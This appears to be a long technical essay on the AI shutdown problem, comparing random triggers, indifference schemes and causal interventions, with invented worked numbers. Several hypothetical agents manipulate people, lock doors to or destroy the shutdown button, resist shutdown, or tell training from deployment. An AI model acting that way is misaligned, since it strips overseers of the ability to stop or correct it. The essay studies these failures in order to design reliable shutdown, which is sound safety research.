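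Barker and colleagues note that cryptographic processing can give extra security when the noise source fails. But a trigger's output would still look random after such a failure, even though an algorithm was now computing it from numbers already stored in the machine, and an agent that read those numbers could know the outcome in advance.

Adding more copies of the same source is a weak remedy. NIST counts several copies of one physical source as a single source. An example is a set of eight ring oscillators, electronic loops whose slightly irregular timing supplies the randomness. Kelsey's *Health tests in 90B* lists oscillators locking together among the causes of total failure, which is a reason for caution. Even different kinds of source may depend on each other, and NIST gives no credit for the randomness that additional sources contribute.

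Health tests catch some of these faults, but tests that run continuously usually detect only gross failures. A source may also release bad numbers before a test has enough evidence to flag them, so even a brief fault can cause a false shutdown. Kelsey (2023) distinguishes total failures, which tests must detect immediately, from smaller shortfalls in randomness, which they must detect "sufficiently soon".

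An alarm needs a separate signal so that the agent and its operators don't confuse it with the trigger. NIST recommends a false-alarm probability between 2⁻²⁰ (roughly one in a million) and 2⁻⁴⁰. If every alarm shut the system down as a precaution, and the trigger fired with probability 10⁻⁹ per draw, false alarms at a rate of 2⁻²⁰ could outnumber genuine firings by almost a thousand to one.

A bug in AMD's "Zen 5" processors illustrates several of these problems. In October 2025, AMD (2025) disclosed that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of an instruction that programs use to request random numbers from the hardware may return 0 too often while reporting success. A trigger that fires whenever a 32-bit number comes out as 0 should fire about once in 4.3 billion draws. On an affected chip, it could fire much more often because the fault produces zeros that look like genuine draws.

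AMD also warned that an attacker with access to the machine could influence the numbers, and an agent whose code runs on the same chip might be able to do the same. One workaround AMD suggested was to have software treat 0 as a failure and try again, which would stop this trigger from ever firing. W would then be zero for every plan, and C would be undefined. AMD scheduled permanent fixes, but a designer can avoid these problems by choosing a number that software is less likely to treat as a failure and by putting the source on separate hardware.

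Certification under such a standard shows how hard the numbers are to predict under stated operating conditions, but not whether the agent's activity affects them. Engineers would have to test this themselves, for instance by comparing the source's output when the agent's processors are idle and when they are at full load. A million samples, the minimum that NIST requires for validation, would measure the frequency of ones in fair, independent bits to within about 0.1 percentage points. A shift of that size could escape notice, and it would change the rate of the 30-bit trigger by about 6%. An agent with objective W would sacrifice as much as 0.58 of its 10 units for such a change.

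## What still goes wrong when the trigger is set cleanly?

Suppose the agent's causal model is correct and the engineers have isolated the random source perfectly. The agent can't tie the trigger to a lottery ticket, and it doesn't suspect tampering. It may still make bad bets, manipulate people and ignore signs that they are about to shut it down. (Figures without a named source are invented.)

### Bad bets

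In Fallenstein's version of Armstrong's design, a random event very occasionally blocks the signal from the button. She suggested a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for this event and showed that the agent acts as if each possible world w had the probability

P*(w) = P(no press) × P(w | no press) + P(press) × P(w | press, blocked)

This is the agent's effective distribution. If the chance of a press is one half, it differs from the real distribution as follows.

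| What happens | Real probability | Effective probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Somebody presses it and the event blocks the signal | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ | 0.5 |
| Somebody presses it and the signal gets through | almost exactly 0.5 | 0 |

The formula deletes the worlds where the signal gets through and gives their probability to the worlds where it doesn't.

Fallenstein imagined the agent owning 100 units and offering a businessperson a bet. The agent promises to make sure that somebody presses the button. If the signal gets through, the businessperson takes all 100 units, and if the event blocks the signal, the businessperson pays the agent 1,000. The businessperson accepts, and the agent loses everything. The agent offers the bet because a press guarantees a blocked signal under its effective distribution, so it values the bet at 1,100 and keeping its money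 at only 100.

The agent can stake 100 units on the signal being blocked even when it knows the real odds, because if the signal gets through, the compensation credits it with what it would have had after a blocked signal. It then scores 1,100 while owning nothing. It would stake the same 100 units to win just one. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this behaviour "effective disbelief" and list it among the aims of indifference methods. An agent that plans exactly as if the signal will fail also bets that way, so designers can't remove the bets and keep the planning unchanged.

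Taylor's agent makes a different mistake: it overpays for bets that the button will fail. Its score counts only the days when her hidden die moves or holds the button, and on those days the button's position doesn't depend on what people want. Suppose people push the button on 10% of days and the die blocks it on one day in a thousand. A ticket pays 100 if somebody pushes the button and it stays up. This happens on one day in 10,000, so the ticket is worth 0.01. But somebody pushes the button on 10% of the days when the die blocks it, so the agent would pay up to 10. (This assumes that U_S, which rewards shutting down, doesn't depend on money.) An agent with no die that calculated with do(no press) would pay the same.

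Keeping the agent away from bookmakers would not be enough, because ordinary projects are bets too. Building a factory, for instance, is a bet that nobody will shut the agent down before the factory opens. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can always satisfy both of the following conditions without having circular preferences:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make an event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
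- **Weak indifference.** If one action has the higher expected utility given the event, and also given its absence, the agent prefers that action, however it affects the event's probability.

In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one of them will win. The agent sends a courier to one of the two countries with a bet on the result. The courier is an eloquent pacifist who urges his hosts to surrender, so whichever country he visits has a 10% chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against his hosts. The last column below, added to the original table, scores each plan by intervening on the result of the war, with half the weight on each winner.

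| Plan | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility | Score with do() |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Visit Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Visit Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Visit Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

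The sane pure bets condition requires the agent to bet against whichever country the courier visits. Weak indifference requires an agent that has bet on Southland to prefer that the courier visit Southland rather than Northland, since that pays 0.1 more whoever wins. For the same reason, an agent that has bet on Northland must prefer a visit to Northland. These four preferences form a cycle.

The agent that intervenes breaks the circle by making bad bets. It bets on the country that its own courier is about to talk into surrender, which saves the fee of 0.1 but loses 0.7 in expected utility. A commenter mapped the story onto shutdown. A victory for Northland stands for no shutdown. Visiting Northland stands for behaviour that looks dangerous and will probably get the agent shut down, and betting on Northland stands for building factories and laboratories that would need winding down. An agent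 that visits Northland and bets on it therefore alarms its operators while starting projects it will almost certainly never finish.

Given its result, the post recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions only in limited ways, with a known bound on the loss. For a random trigger, capping what the agent can stake on any one project might provide such a bound, but nobody has worked out how large the cap could safely be.

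### People who resist when the button fails

Taylor credits Yudkowsky with pointing out a more dangerous problem. If people push the button and it doesn't move, they will try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. An agent that plans for a button that can't go down has a reason to prevent these attempts, for instance by psychologically manipulating people.

Suppose people want to shut the agent down on 10% of days and always push the button on those days. A day's work is worth 100 units, but only 20 if people push a button that doesn't work and then cut the power cables. The agent can give up 3 units to manipulate people into never cutting the cables.

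| How the agent supposes that the button stays up | Leave people alone | Manipulate them |
|---|---|---|
| Given no press | 100 | 97 |
| do(no press) | 92 | 97 |

Conditioning gives the better plan here. An agent that conditions on the button staying up infers that nobody wanted to press it, so it expects that nobody will cut the cables and that manipulation would waste 3 units. Intervening cuts the arrow from people's intentions to the button, which is meant to ensure that the agent gains nothing by changing those intentions. But the intentions can still lead people to cut the cables. In the agent's model, on one day in ten, people want a shutdown, push the button, see that nothing happens and look for the cables.

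In principle, people could agree in advance to do nothing if the button jams. Taylor called this plan brittle and unrealistic. People would have to leave a system running just after deciding it should stop.

Armstrong argues that the agent ends up comparing the wrong worlds. Designers want it to compare a world where people chose not to press the button with one where they chose to press it. But when a rare event blocks the signal, the agent considers a world where people pressed the button and it didn't work. Those people might try again, or panic because something so improbable has just happened. In *translation counterfactual* he makes the same objection to an event that forces the button down, since a press that nobody chose will generally lead to different rewards from one that somebody did. *Stop button* describes a possible remedy, which is to intervene on whether people want to press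 the button instead of on the button itself.

### Ignored warnings

Cutting the arrows into the button also makes warnings useless to the agent. A comment on *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, where Taylor set out her scheme with Olah, gives an example. Somebody tosses a fair coin. An AI sees the result and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses a button if the coin landed heads. The AI earns α for a paperclip if the button is pressed and β for a staple if it isn't, so it should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails.

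Under the scheme, the AI gives each state of the button its real probability of one half, but sets the state by intervention. Its score is

½ × (α × P(paperclip) + β × P(staple))

The coin doesn't appear in the formula, because under do(press) and do(no press) it has no connection with the button. Let α be 3 and β be 2.

| Policy | AI's score | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
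| Always make a staple | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paperclip after heads, staple after tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Staple after heads, paperclip after tails | 1.25 | 0 |

The AI always makes paperclips and loses 1 unit on average. It rates the best and worst policies equally. If α equalled β, it would be indifferent among all four policies.

One person replying in the comments defended this behaviour. They argued that the AI should ignore the coin because the coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the designers told the AI to ignore effects that pass through the button. The original commenter answered that designers want the AI to react to events correlated with a press, but not to try to influence the press.

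The first demand is reasonable, since real warnings carry useful information. People may reach for the button several turns before they press it, perhaps because lightning has struck the AI or the AI has made far too many paperclips. A well-designed AI would take this as a sign that its goal was wrong and begin a safe shutdown early. The AI in Hobson's *stop buttons and causal graphs* would ignore the approaching hand even when about to start a chemical process that is dangerous to interrupt.

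The commenter hoped someone would either find a design that meets both demands or prove that none exists. Taylor had apparently mentioned a design that reacts to warnings but isn't reflectively consistent, meaning the agent would want to replace its own decision rule.

### Stratified indifference

Armstrong's "stratified indifference" avoids forcing the button either way. It asks what people would have chosen if the AI had taken some default action, such as doing nothing, and uses the answer to decide which utility function counts:

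P(wouldn't press) × E[U_N | a, wouldn't press] + P(would press) × E[U_S | a, would press]

Here, "would" refers to what people do after the default action. The AI then works out the consequences of its actual action, a, in each group of worlds.

This solves resistance in the example above. If people press the button on 10% of days by default and a shutdown is worth 10, leaving them alone scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91, while manipulating them scores 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 10 = 88.3. The AI never plans for a button that doesn't work, so it has no reason to protect the cables.

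Stratified indifference also makes use of the coin. All the worlds where people would press contain heads, and all the others contain tails, so matching the coin scores ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5, its real value. The lottery exploit, in which an AI ties people's choice between two goals to a lottery ticket, fails too. In Armstrong's example, doing this would raise the AI's score from 0.325 to 0.75 with fixed weights of one half, but lowers it to 0.3 under stratified indifference.

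The agent can still accept some bad bets. *An Impossibility Proof* describes a wager that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. A stratified agent would accept this wager if U_S doesn't count paperclips, because the million are destroyed only in worlds where the agent no longer cares about them.

The main drawback is a loss of human control. Suppose people would leave an idle AI running, but they press the button after it does something alarming. The formula depends on what they would have done by default, so the AI still pursues U_N. It therefore disregards the presses people make because of its own conduct, which are the main reason for having a button. Armstrong acknowledged that the AI has no particular incentive to preserve the mechanism through which people choose its goal. A commenter summed up the objective as finding out whether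 people are "patient" enough to leave an idle AI running. Once the AI knows the answer, a real press may give it no new information, and it may ignore the press.

Armstrong and O'Rourke formalise a closely related method, the "policy counterfactual", and prove that whether something would have happened under a default policy is always an unriggable event. In their concert example, the default is to ask everybody for ID, and the robot's bar reward depends on whether a customer would have received a wristband under that policy. Asking everybody for ID is a bad way to run a concert, with an expected reward of −1 per person, but it would show who is an adult. A robot that uses the default only to define its reward, without following it, therefore gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method doesn't suit designers who want people to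 have real control over the agent.

### Translation

*Translation counterfactual* keeps the agent's beliefs accurate and changes what a press does. In Armstrong's example, the AI will pursue one reward if people press the button and another if they don't, and each is equally likely. The AI then does something that raises the chance of a press to 3/4. To cancel the effect, the designers let some presses fail to change the reward:

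| | Pursues the reward for a press | Pursues the reward for no press |
|---|---|---|
| People press | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| People don't press | 0 | 1/4 |

Each reward still has a total probability of one half, so the AI gains nothing by changing how often people press the button. It also doesn't have to imagine a jammed button or treat an unlikely event as certain. But people press in 3/4 of cases and the press takes effect in only 1/2 of cases, so the AI disregards one press in three. That might be acceptable for a button that switches between two harmless jobs. As a shutdown mechanism, it has the same defect as stratified indifference, because the button becomes less reliable when the AI's behaviour has made people more likely to use it.

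### Causal utility mixing

A commenter on *An Impossibility Proof* proposed keeping the interventions and fixing the weights. "Causal utility mixing" scores an action a by

λ_N × E[U_N | do(a), do(no press)] + λ_S × E[U_S | do(a), do(press)]

Designers choose the two weights based on how worried they initially are about needing to shut the agent down. Once the agent knows whether anyone has pressed the button, it switches to the matching utility function. Hobson's design, which cuts the causal arrows and uses even odds, is the special case where the weights are equal.

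Fixed weights remove a fault in Olah and Taylor's scheme, which needs its weights to match the real probability of a press. Taylor's post describes a ten-step game. On each step, an AI can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy it. People press the button once there are eight paperclips. The AI scores one point for each paperclip if the button is not pressed, and one point for each step it spends shut down if the button is pressed.

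If the AI plans to work until the press, a press is certain, so shutting down at the start is better. If it plans to shut down at the start, nobody will press, so working is better. A commenter calculated that the scheme settles on a random mixture of working with probability 5/9 and shutting down at once with probability 4/9. The AI values this mixture at 50/9 points (about 5.6) but actually earns 10/9 (about 1.1). With equal fixed weights, working until the press scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 and shutting down at once scores 5, so the AI works until people press the button and then stops.

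Taylor's die supplies a utility function that represents causal utility mixing for a single press, since the function's expected value is the same weighted sum multiplied by ε. The commenter thought that no utility function could represent the mixing, and that the agent must therefore be irrational in some way, but the bets that look irrational are the ones an ordinary utility maximiser would make if it cared only about rare days.

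Causal utility mixing doesn't fix any of the three main problems. It doesn't account for the coin, since neither weight changes when a warning arrives, and it still assigns 97 to manipulation and 92 to restraint. It also seems to fail the commenter's own test case, in which an AI can raise human intelligence either through a careful programme of studies or with a virus that works sooner but also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. Neither plan carries any real risk of the shutdown button being pressed.

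Suppose the studies are worth 100, the virus is worth 150, and a shutdown after either is worth 10. With equal weights, the studies score 55 and the virus scores 80. The virus scores higher because it is faster, and do(no press) doesn't change that. The agent would choose the studies only if U_N or U_S counted the change in people's values as a loss. The commenter's objection to sane pure bets is sound, because we would not want an agent to choose the virus, but intervening on the button doesn't prevent that choice.

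### Rewarding the agent as though it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) does away with the rare event. It lets the agent freely refuse any shutdown request or other change to its goal. The new reward for an action is the value the agent predicts it would get under its original goal if it took that action and refused, plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts. The agent maximises this reward one step at a time, so it has no incentive to preserve its goal for later steps.

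Hudson illustrates this with a robot crossing a grid to reach a target. One tile on the way may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. The values below are invented, with δ set to 0.1.

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target and accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
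| Disable requests first and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed goal makes the robot go straight to the target and accept any request. Hudson reports that the method produced the intended behaviour in gridworld experiments. Used as a prompt, it also greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to stop a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

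This improves on a random trigger in one respect. The agent really can refuse at any time, so it doesn't have to plan around a one-in-a-billion event. Hudson criticises Thornley's agents for treating a very small chance of continuing after a shutdown command as guaranteed.

But the argument works only if refusing carries no penalty, and people may resist an agent that refuses, just as they may when a button jams. If they would cut the power, the predicted value of going straight and refusing might fall from 10 to 8. Disabling requests first would then be the best plan, at 9.1 with the bonus. Warnings also have little effect, because the agent chooses its other actions as if it were going to refuse. For example, it could start a month's work an hour before a shutdown that it intends to accept.

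### Improbable combinations

In the button example, people push on one day in ten and the button stays up on the other nine, so neither event is unusual. With Taylor's die, a push and a button that stays up coincide on only one day in 10,000, but an agent that plans with do(no press) gives the combination a probability of one in ten. Intervening therefore keeps the agent from assuming improbable causes, but makes it plan for improbable combinations of events instead. This is an improvement when nothing reacts to the combination, as in the computer network, where the agent handed over quietly because nobody checked the log, but it makes things worse when people can see that the button hasn't worked. An agent that merely conditioned on an idle button would have left those people alone.

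## What does the agent conclude when it later sees that the trigger has fired?

An agent that plans under do(T = 1) intends to hand over quietly, because it gives tampering its ordinary probability of one in a million. Suppose that one morning the record really does read 1. The agent now has an observation to explain. If it updates its ordinary world model on T = 1, it does the same sum as an agent that conditioned from the start. The probability of tampering rises to 90.8%, the value of handing over falls from 9.999992 to 2.7, and locking the network down is still worth 6. The agent therefore drops its plan at the only moment when the plan applies. (Figures without a named source are again invented.)

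The change of mind also undermines the agent's preparations. Suppose a lockdown is worth 6 if the agent has prepared for it and 4 otherwise. An agent that expects to hand over prepares nothing, so when T reads 1 it compares 4 with 2.7 and carries out an unprepared lockdown. Foresight doesn't help, because an agent that predicts its change of mind knows it will lock the network down whatever it plans now. Even under do(T = 1), it therefore prefers a prepared lockdown to an unprepared one, so it cancels passwords in advance on ordinary days, just as an agent that conditions would.

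The reversal happens only if the cause of the record matters to the agent. The AI in *stop buttons and causal graphs* switches off when it sees that the button is down. Its utility depends on the button's state, not on who pressed it, so it has no reason to reconsider.

### Single actions and whole policies

One might hope to prevent the reversal by having the agent evaluate a whole policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history, instead of one action at a time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, work out when this makes a difference. For an agent that intervenes on its own action a after a history h, the probability of the next observation e is

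P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

Here s is the hidden state of the world, such as whether there is an intruder. The intervention stops the agent from treating its own action as evidence about s. But the history h includes the reading T = 1, so the chance of an intruder under P(s | h) is still 90.8%. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all of the agent's future actions gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone.

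The difference does matter to evidential agents, which treat their own actions as evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Evidential agents refuse to pet the kitten because petting suggests infection. The visit costs 4 units and an untreated infection does 10 units of harm, so for an agent that refuses, the visit is worth it only if the chance of infection is above 40%. An agent that conditions on its whole policy counts its future refusal as evidence of health from the start, so it skips the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next action doesn't count the refusal as evidence until it meets the kitten, so it pays for the visit.

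Besides switching from actions to policies, the trigger agent must therefore choose its policy before it reads the record, while do(T = 1) is in force, and then follow that policy without recalculating.

| How the agent evaluates a handover | Chance of an intruder | Value |
|---|---|---|
| After reading T = 1, intervening on its next action | 90.8% | 2.7 |
| After reading T = 1, intervening on all its future actions | 90.8% | 2.7 |
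| Before reading T, as part of a policy under do(T = 1) | 10⁻⁶ | 9.999992 |

### Imposed wishes and real ones

The same difficulty came up in the discussion of *Stop button*, with a person's wish in place of the trigger record. The AI in that proposal maximises

E[U_S | do(people want to press)] + E[U_N | do(nobody wants to press)]

where U_S rewards a press followed by a shutdown. To calculate each term, the AI simulates the future and keeps resetting people's wishes to the chosen value, whatever its model predicts they would want. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating them.

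A critic who posts as So8res asked how this AI would treat people's real wish to press the shutdown button. On Monday, its prospects worsen and a shutdown begins to look attractive. It doesn't frighten people into pressing the button, because only an imposed wish counts. On Tuesday, it sets up machinery to kill everyone, and people want to stop it. It locks the doors to the button, because their wish has ordinary causes and so doesn't count. So8res couldn't see why the AI would disregard wishes it had caused on Monday but respect such wishes on Tuesday. Another commenter objected that the AI would assume nobody had pressed the button even after somebody had.

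The post answers this by applying the intervention to a whole policy. Engineers would train the AI in two kinds of simulation. In the first, people start wanting to press the button at some point, and the AI earns its reward by shutting down. In the second, nobody ever wants to press it, and the AI earns its reward through ordinary work. The AI can't directly see which kind it is in, so it learns to watch people. It acts as if each kind had a probability of one half. Since the wish occurs only in the first kind, an AI that sees the wish concludes that it is in that kind and shuts down. The simulations also include whatever the AI did earlier to provoke people, so it learns to respect wishes that appear to have ordinary causes.

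If the AI instead recalculated its objective before every action, it would impose both wishes again each time, so a real press would never settle which wish people actually had. This is consistent with the theorem above, which concerns interventions on the agent's own actions and leaves its observations in place. The one advantage the author saw in recalculating is that the AI would never conclude that nobody wants to stop it and then destroy the button.

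An AI with a policy-level objective might destroy the shutdown button. Suppose that in the first kind of simulation there is a 1% chance each day that people start wanting a shutdown. A shutdown is worth 10 units, and destroying the button would save 0.1 units by preventing accidental presses. After 459 days without any sign that people want a shutdown, the AI is about 99% sure that it is in the second kind of simulation, and it destroys the button.

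What the AI infers from a wish also depends on when it expects wishes to be informative. So8res considered a version in which one coin toss determines what people want at first, and a later toss determines both what they want from then on and whether the AI should stop. The waiting time for the second toss has a half-life of one year. By day three, there is only a 0.6% chance that the second toss has happened, so a wish to stop the AI raises the chance that it should stop from 50% to just 50.3%. If shutting down is worth 10 and carrying on is worth 100, the AI resists shutdown. The author avoided this flaw by having nobody ever want to press the button in the simulations that reward work.

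The AI must also decide whether the button was really pressed. One commenter pointed out that a camera image might be fake, and that an AI with a lot to lose would have an incentive to disable the button until it was sure. With the values just given, the AI would shut down only if it were at least 91% confident that the press was real. The author agreed that designers would have to balance the two utilities against the harm from each kind of error.

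So8res's main objection was that a capable AI would notice that its actions in the real world affect whether people want a shutdown, which they never do in training. Training would also teach the AI to work out what causes what, since this helps it make paperclips, and it could apply that general ability to people's wishes. It might conclude that it had left training and that its objective didn't cover the new situation, and prevent a shutdown in the meantime. The author replied that a neural network can learn an exception to a general rule if every training episode contradicts the rule. The author also argued that the AI would shut down at the first sign that people wanted it to, before it had collected much evidence that they were reacting to it.

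In a follow-up, *information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, the author conceded that the objection is strong for other uses of the method. The post's example is an AI that orders food for a meetup. In training, people state their preferences at random times, but in reality they object just after the AI suggests something they dislike. If an objection follows a suggestion by chance one time in 20 during training, five such coincidences in a row would happen about once in 3.2 million runs of five. Training would hardly penalise a policy that stops respecting objections after the fifth, so the AI could learn such a policy. The author concluded that real events should not look like "astronomical coincidences" by the standards of training.

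The author has the better case about shutdown, because the signal carries one bit and calls for an immediate response. But the argument depends on the AI learning little about its influence on people before anyone wants to stop it. An AI that works with people for months will constantly see them react to it, and it could guess that their wish for a shutdown is also a reaction. Neither side offered an experiment. So8res accepted that an AI which assumes it can't affect people's wish for a shutdown has no reason to deceive them about its purposes, but distrusted any design that relies on an AI never discovering something true.

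So8res also described a related design that relies less on false beliefs. The AI acts as if a hidden variable, which it can't influence, determined whether it should stop. It doesn't treat the button as evidence about this variable. When somebody presses the button, the AI starts acting as if the variable were true. The drawback is that this AI has no incentive to keep the button in place.

### Committing to the handover

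A designer could likewise have the trigger agent choose a policy under do(T = 1) and follow it regardless of what it later believes. This prevents the reversal, but the agent then hands the network to real intruders.

| Actual cause of the record | Probability given T = 1 | Committed agent hands over | Suspicious agent locks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 90.8% | 2 | 6 |
| Malfunction | 9.1% | 10 | 6 |
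| Random source | 0.09% | 10 | 6 |
| Average | | 2.7 | 6 |

The commitment loses 4 units if there was tampering and gains 4 if there wasn't, so it loses about 3.3 on average each time the record reads 1. A company with 10,000 copies would see this about four times a year and lose about 13 units annually. If handing over to an intruder were worth −990 instead of 2, the annual loss would be about 3,600 units. The loss could also grow, since anyone who learns about the commitment knows they can obtain the network by setting T to 1.

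The agent also becomes less responsive to other evidence of an intruder. Suppose an alarm sounds 99% of the time when there is an intruder and one time in 10,000 when there isn't. An agent that has updated on T = 1 and then hears the alarm is 99.999% sure of tampering. A policy chosen under do(T = 1) uses a prior of one in a million, so the alarm raises the probability of an intruder only to about 1%. Handing over is then worth 9.92, so the agent still hands over. Only evidence a million times more likely with an intruder than without one would change the plan.

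While planning, the agent would welcome the commitment. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pays to bind itself in Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. A causal agent normally takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. Before the prediction, however, it would pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. It then takes only the closed box and ends up with $700,000. The trigger agent has a similar reason to bind itself. Under do(T = 1), a handover is worth almost 4 units more than a prepared lockdown, so the agent would give up nearly that much to guarantee the handover.

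Once T reads 1, however, the agent would sacrifice up to 3.3 units to escape. Designers could have a simple script carry out the handover, but would then have to protect the script from the agent. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the subagents commit to the handover by agreeing in advance to give up control. To cover a button that somebody could press at any time, the proposal adds one subagent for each possible time of the first press.

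Taylor's hidden die removes the agent's incentive to escape. Suppose the agent's score counts only the days when the random source fires. After reading T = 1, the agent still assigns tampering a 90.8% probability, but days when only tampering set T to 1 score 0 whatever it does. The random source accounts for 0.0908% of cases, so handing over scores 0.00908 and locking down scores 0.00545. The agent therefore prefers to hand over, as long as it can't see the source. Its owners still bear the full loss from the commitment, because the agent's score ignores what happens on days of real tampering.

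### Making the record believable

Designers could instead make genuine firings common enough for the agent to believe the record. For the agent to be 99% sure that a recorded firing was genuine, the random source has to fire at the rate calculated earlier, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a day.

At that rate, a handover is worth about 9.9 after the record reads 1, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan. It also responds properly to other evidence. If the alarm rings, the chance of tampering rises from 0.9% to about 99%, and the agent locks the network down. As before, the drawback is that every firing shuts down a working system.

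### Training with forced triggers

Drills are an easier way to produce firings. Engineers could force the trigger on a randomly chosen 1% of training days and reward a quiet handover. During training, only about one record of a firing in 10,000 would come from tampering, so handing over would be the right response. After deployment the drills stop, and tampering is again the most likely cause of such a record. So8res's objection therefore applies here too, because an agent that can tell deployment from training has no reason to respond as it did in the drills.

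The agent may not know for certain whether it is still in training, in which case reading T = 1 is evidence that it is. A record of T = 1 is about 9,000 times more likely on a training day than on a day in deployment. Suppose the agent initially puts the probability that it is still in training at only 0.1%. After reading T = 1, it raises this to 90%, puts tampering at 9%, and hands over. It would hand over as long as its initial probability of being in training was at least one in 11,000. The training explanation is bizarre and happens to suit the designers, but they would be relying on the agent's mistaken belief that it is in a drill.

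They could make the belief true by continuing the drills after deployment. Drills at a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a day would interrupt each system about once every 25 years, and the operators could restart it within minutes. Each drill would have to start at the random source so that the device log and all other records matched those of a genuine firing. The agent would then see no coincidence that it hadn't seen in training. However, an agent that expects a restart may neglect whatever matters only in a permanent shutdown, such as passing on unfinished work.

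| Remedy | When T reads 1 | When the alarm also rings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to a policy chosen under do(T = 1) | Hands over | Hands over | Gives the network to real intruders |
| Frequent genuine firings | Hands over | Locks down | Shuts down working systems |
| Drills in training only | Hands over if it may still be in training | Locks down | Fails if the agent recognises deployment |
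| Drills that continue after deployment | Hands over | Locks down | The agent may expect a restart |

For the computer network, continued drills seem best because they make the agent's ordinary beliefs support the plan. Commitment is easier to defend when a mistaken handover does little harm, or when designers worry more about an agent that finds reasons not to shut down than about an intruder who triggers a shutdown.

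Recent studies offer only indirect evidence about how today's language models would explain a fired trigger. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared the probabilities that language models assign to sentences about improbable and impossible events. In the hardest condition, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, which is no better than guessing. An agent built on such a model might wrongly rank tampering, malfunction and a genuine firing by likelihood. But the study measured how models predict text, which may differ from how they explain an event they have observed.

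*Propensity Inference* (2026) used GPT-5 to search a random sample of transcripts for cases where a model suspected, without prompting, that its situation was a test or a simulation. The researchers checked the positive results by hand and found that those for models other than Anthropic's Claude were false or ambiguous. The scan could miss suspicions that a model didn't write down, and it didn't measure whether a rare event makes suspicion more likely. A more direct experiment would give a model a trigger record and stated rates for drills, tampering and malfunction, then vary those rates to see whether the model's explanation and its choice between handing over and locking down change as Bayes' rule requires.

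## What must the agent's causal model get right?

To condition on T = 1, an agent needs only a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of events. To calculate do(T = 1), it also needs to know which events cause which, and it can be wrong about this in ways that ordinary observation never exposes. (Figures without a named source are again invented.)

The model first needs separate variables for the trigger and the shutdown. A neural network trained on logs might represent "the trigger fired" and "the system went down" as a single feature, because the two nearly always occur together. Setting that feature would impose the shutdown along with the trigger, so the agent would never consider whether the shutdown hardware works. The shutdown variable also needs a careful definition. Carey and Everitt point out, for example, that pulling the plug could be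 dangerous if the system runs an electricity network.

The model must also have the right arrows around the trigger. If it has no arrow from the record to the relay that cuts the power, the agent will conclude that it keeps running under do(T = 1). An extra arrow into the record does little harm because the intervention deletes it, but a missing one matters if the omitted cause also affects the outcome.

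Finally, intervening on the trigger must leave the other mechanisms unchanged. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, build this into their definition of a causal network, which requires the truncated factorisation to give the right result for every intervention. They add that assuming independent mechanisms amounts to assuming that the process contains no agents. Operators are agents in this sense, because they adapt. Suppose they respond to 95% of trigger records within an hour when nobody intervenes. If engineers start setting the record by hand every week, the operators may learn to ignore it, and the response rate might fall to 40%.

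### Two graphs that fit the same data

Suppose a log shows, for each day, whether the record read "fired" (T = 1) and whether the agent's machines lost power (S = 1).

| T | S | Share of days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 |

A causal graph in which the record causes the relay to cut the power can reproduce the log exactly, and so can one in which power cuts make the detector write false records.

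| | T → S | S → T |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the cause | P(T = 1) = 0.10 | P(S = 1) = 0.18 |
| Effect when the cause is present | P(S = 1 given T = 1) = 0.90 | P(T = 1 given S = 1) = 0.50 |
| Effect when the cause is absent | P(S = 1 given T = 0) = 0.10 | P(T = 1 given S = 0) = 0.012 |
| Power loss, given T = 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Power loss, do(T = 1) | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Conditioning on the record gives a 90% chance that the power is off under both graphs. Intervening on the record gives 90% under the first graph but 18% under the second, where setting the record has no effect on the power. If the first graph is true, an agent that intervenes but believes the second will plan as if it will still be running in 82% of the cases where the trigger fires.

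As with the barometer, a longer log wouldn't help us choose between the two graphs, though exact times might show which event came first. Otherwise, somebody has to set the record by hand and see whether the power is cut. In ten such tests, we should expect about nine power cuts if the first graph is right and about two if the second is.

### A power surge that the model leaves out

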